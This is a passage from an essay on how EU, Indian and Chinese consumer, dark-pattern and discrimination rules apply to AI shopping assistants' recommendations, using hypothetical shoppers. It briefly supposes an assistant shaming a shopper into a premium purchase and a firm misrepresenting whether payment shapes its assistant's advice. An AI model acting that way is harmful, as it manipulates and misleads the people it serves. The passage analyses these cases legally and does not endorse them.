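The Commission considered making companies turn off, by default, features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay. It chose mainly to require an off switch, partly because it worried about disrupting businesses and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves people to protect themselves. Shoppers whose customs differ from an assistant's default face a milder form of the same problem, because they have to notice the setting before they can change it.

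### Rules in India and China

In November 2023, India's consumer protection authority issued guidelines against 13 "dark patterns", or manipulative designs. One of them is confirm shaming, which means using fear, shame, ridicule or guilt to push someone into a purchase for commercial gain. In one of the authority's examples, a travel site makes customers who decline insurance choose the words "I will stay unsecured". An assistant that told a shopper her relatives would lose respect for her unless she bought a premium hamper would probably break this rule.

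The guidelines describe what the seller does, so an official may not need to prove how an average Indian would react, which helps in a country with so many communities. But they are less helpful for judging an honest adviser who mentions shame because the shopper needs to know about it.

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms give individuals more control. Services must let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and choose or delete the tags that describe them. Services also may not use people's preferences or buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. A similar rule on tags would let the Javanese nurse in Ohio delete "Indonesian" and keep "cash at family weddings".

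The Chinese rules also require services to uphold "mainstream values". Of the laws discussed here, they come closest to specifying whose values a recommendation should follow. A pluralist might welcome a default that isn't American, but the state has the final say on what is mainstream and may exclude the view of the woman who wants to choose her own washing machine.

### The law and the four views

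EU law forbids sellers in every member state to deceive or pressure customers. This rule is close to the universalist's floor, but deciding whether a given sentence breaks it takes local knowledge. The Directive also leaves matters of taste and decency to national governments, which may, for example, ban selling in the street because people there dislike it. That goes further towards pluralism than the case about the cream, because a country can ban a practice that misleads nobody.

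The law gives the loyalist much less support. A trader has to meet the standards of honest market practice, but does not owe the customer a fiduciary's loyalty. A shop's assistant may recommend the shop's own kettle as long as the customer can tell whom it works for. Voluntary promises do have some legal force, because the Directive prohibits misleading people about a trader's commitments and motives. If a company falsely tells European shoppers that payment doesn't affect its assistant's advice, an authority may be able to order it to stop. The authority doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company intended to mislead, which resembles Lange's rule that disloyalty can be wrong even when it does no harm.

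Contractualists can point out that these rules have more authority than a company's own document because elected governments and a parliament adopt them. But the process includes only people whom the legislature represents, so a weaver in Pekalongan has no vote on EU rules that affect how European assistants present her cloth. Codes of conduct are another route to agreed rules. If the platform, the batik workshop and the factory signed a code that included the norm on reviews, and the platform advertised that it followed the code, breaking a firm and verifiable commitment in it could be a misleading practice.

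### Advice that is lawful everywhere

None of these laws requires an assistant to recommend an envelope instead of a registry. Suppose the engineer's cousin is getting married in The Hague, and an assistant with no sponsor sends her to look for a registry. It has told her nothing false, hidden no commercial motive and put no pressure on her. The recommendation may not even be a commercial practice under the Directive, which covers conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. The registry is poor advice for this family, but unfair-practices law mostly leaves poor advice to competition between assistants. But a seller would be giving the shopper false information if it listed phone networks she can't use and implied they were available to her.

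Discrimination law addresses the pluralist's complaint about a single default more directly. Since 2000, the EU has prohibited discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services. The ban covers apparently neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Indonesian families in The Hague could argue that a registry default puts them at such a disadvantage. They would have to persuade a court that a less suitable wedding suggestion is a real disadvantage, and the developer could reply that anyone can correct the assistant in one sentence.

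A shopper might have a stronger claim against clumsy tailoring. If the assistant inferred her ethnicity from her name and showed her only hampers, but showed her Dutch neighbours the shop's full range, she could complain that it had treated her less favourably because of her origin. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits may therefore prefer to give everyone the same mediocre advice.
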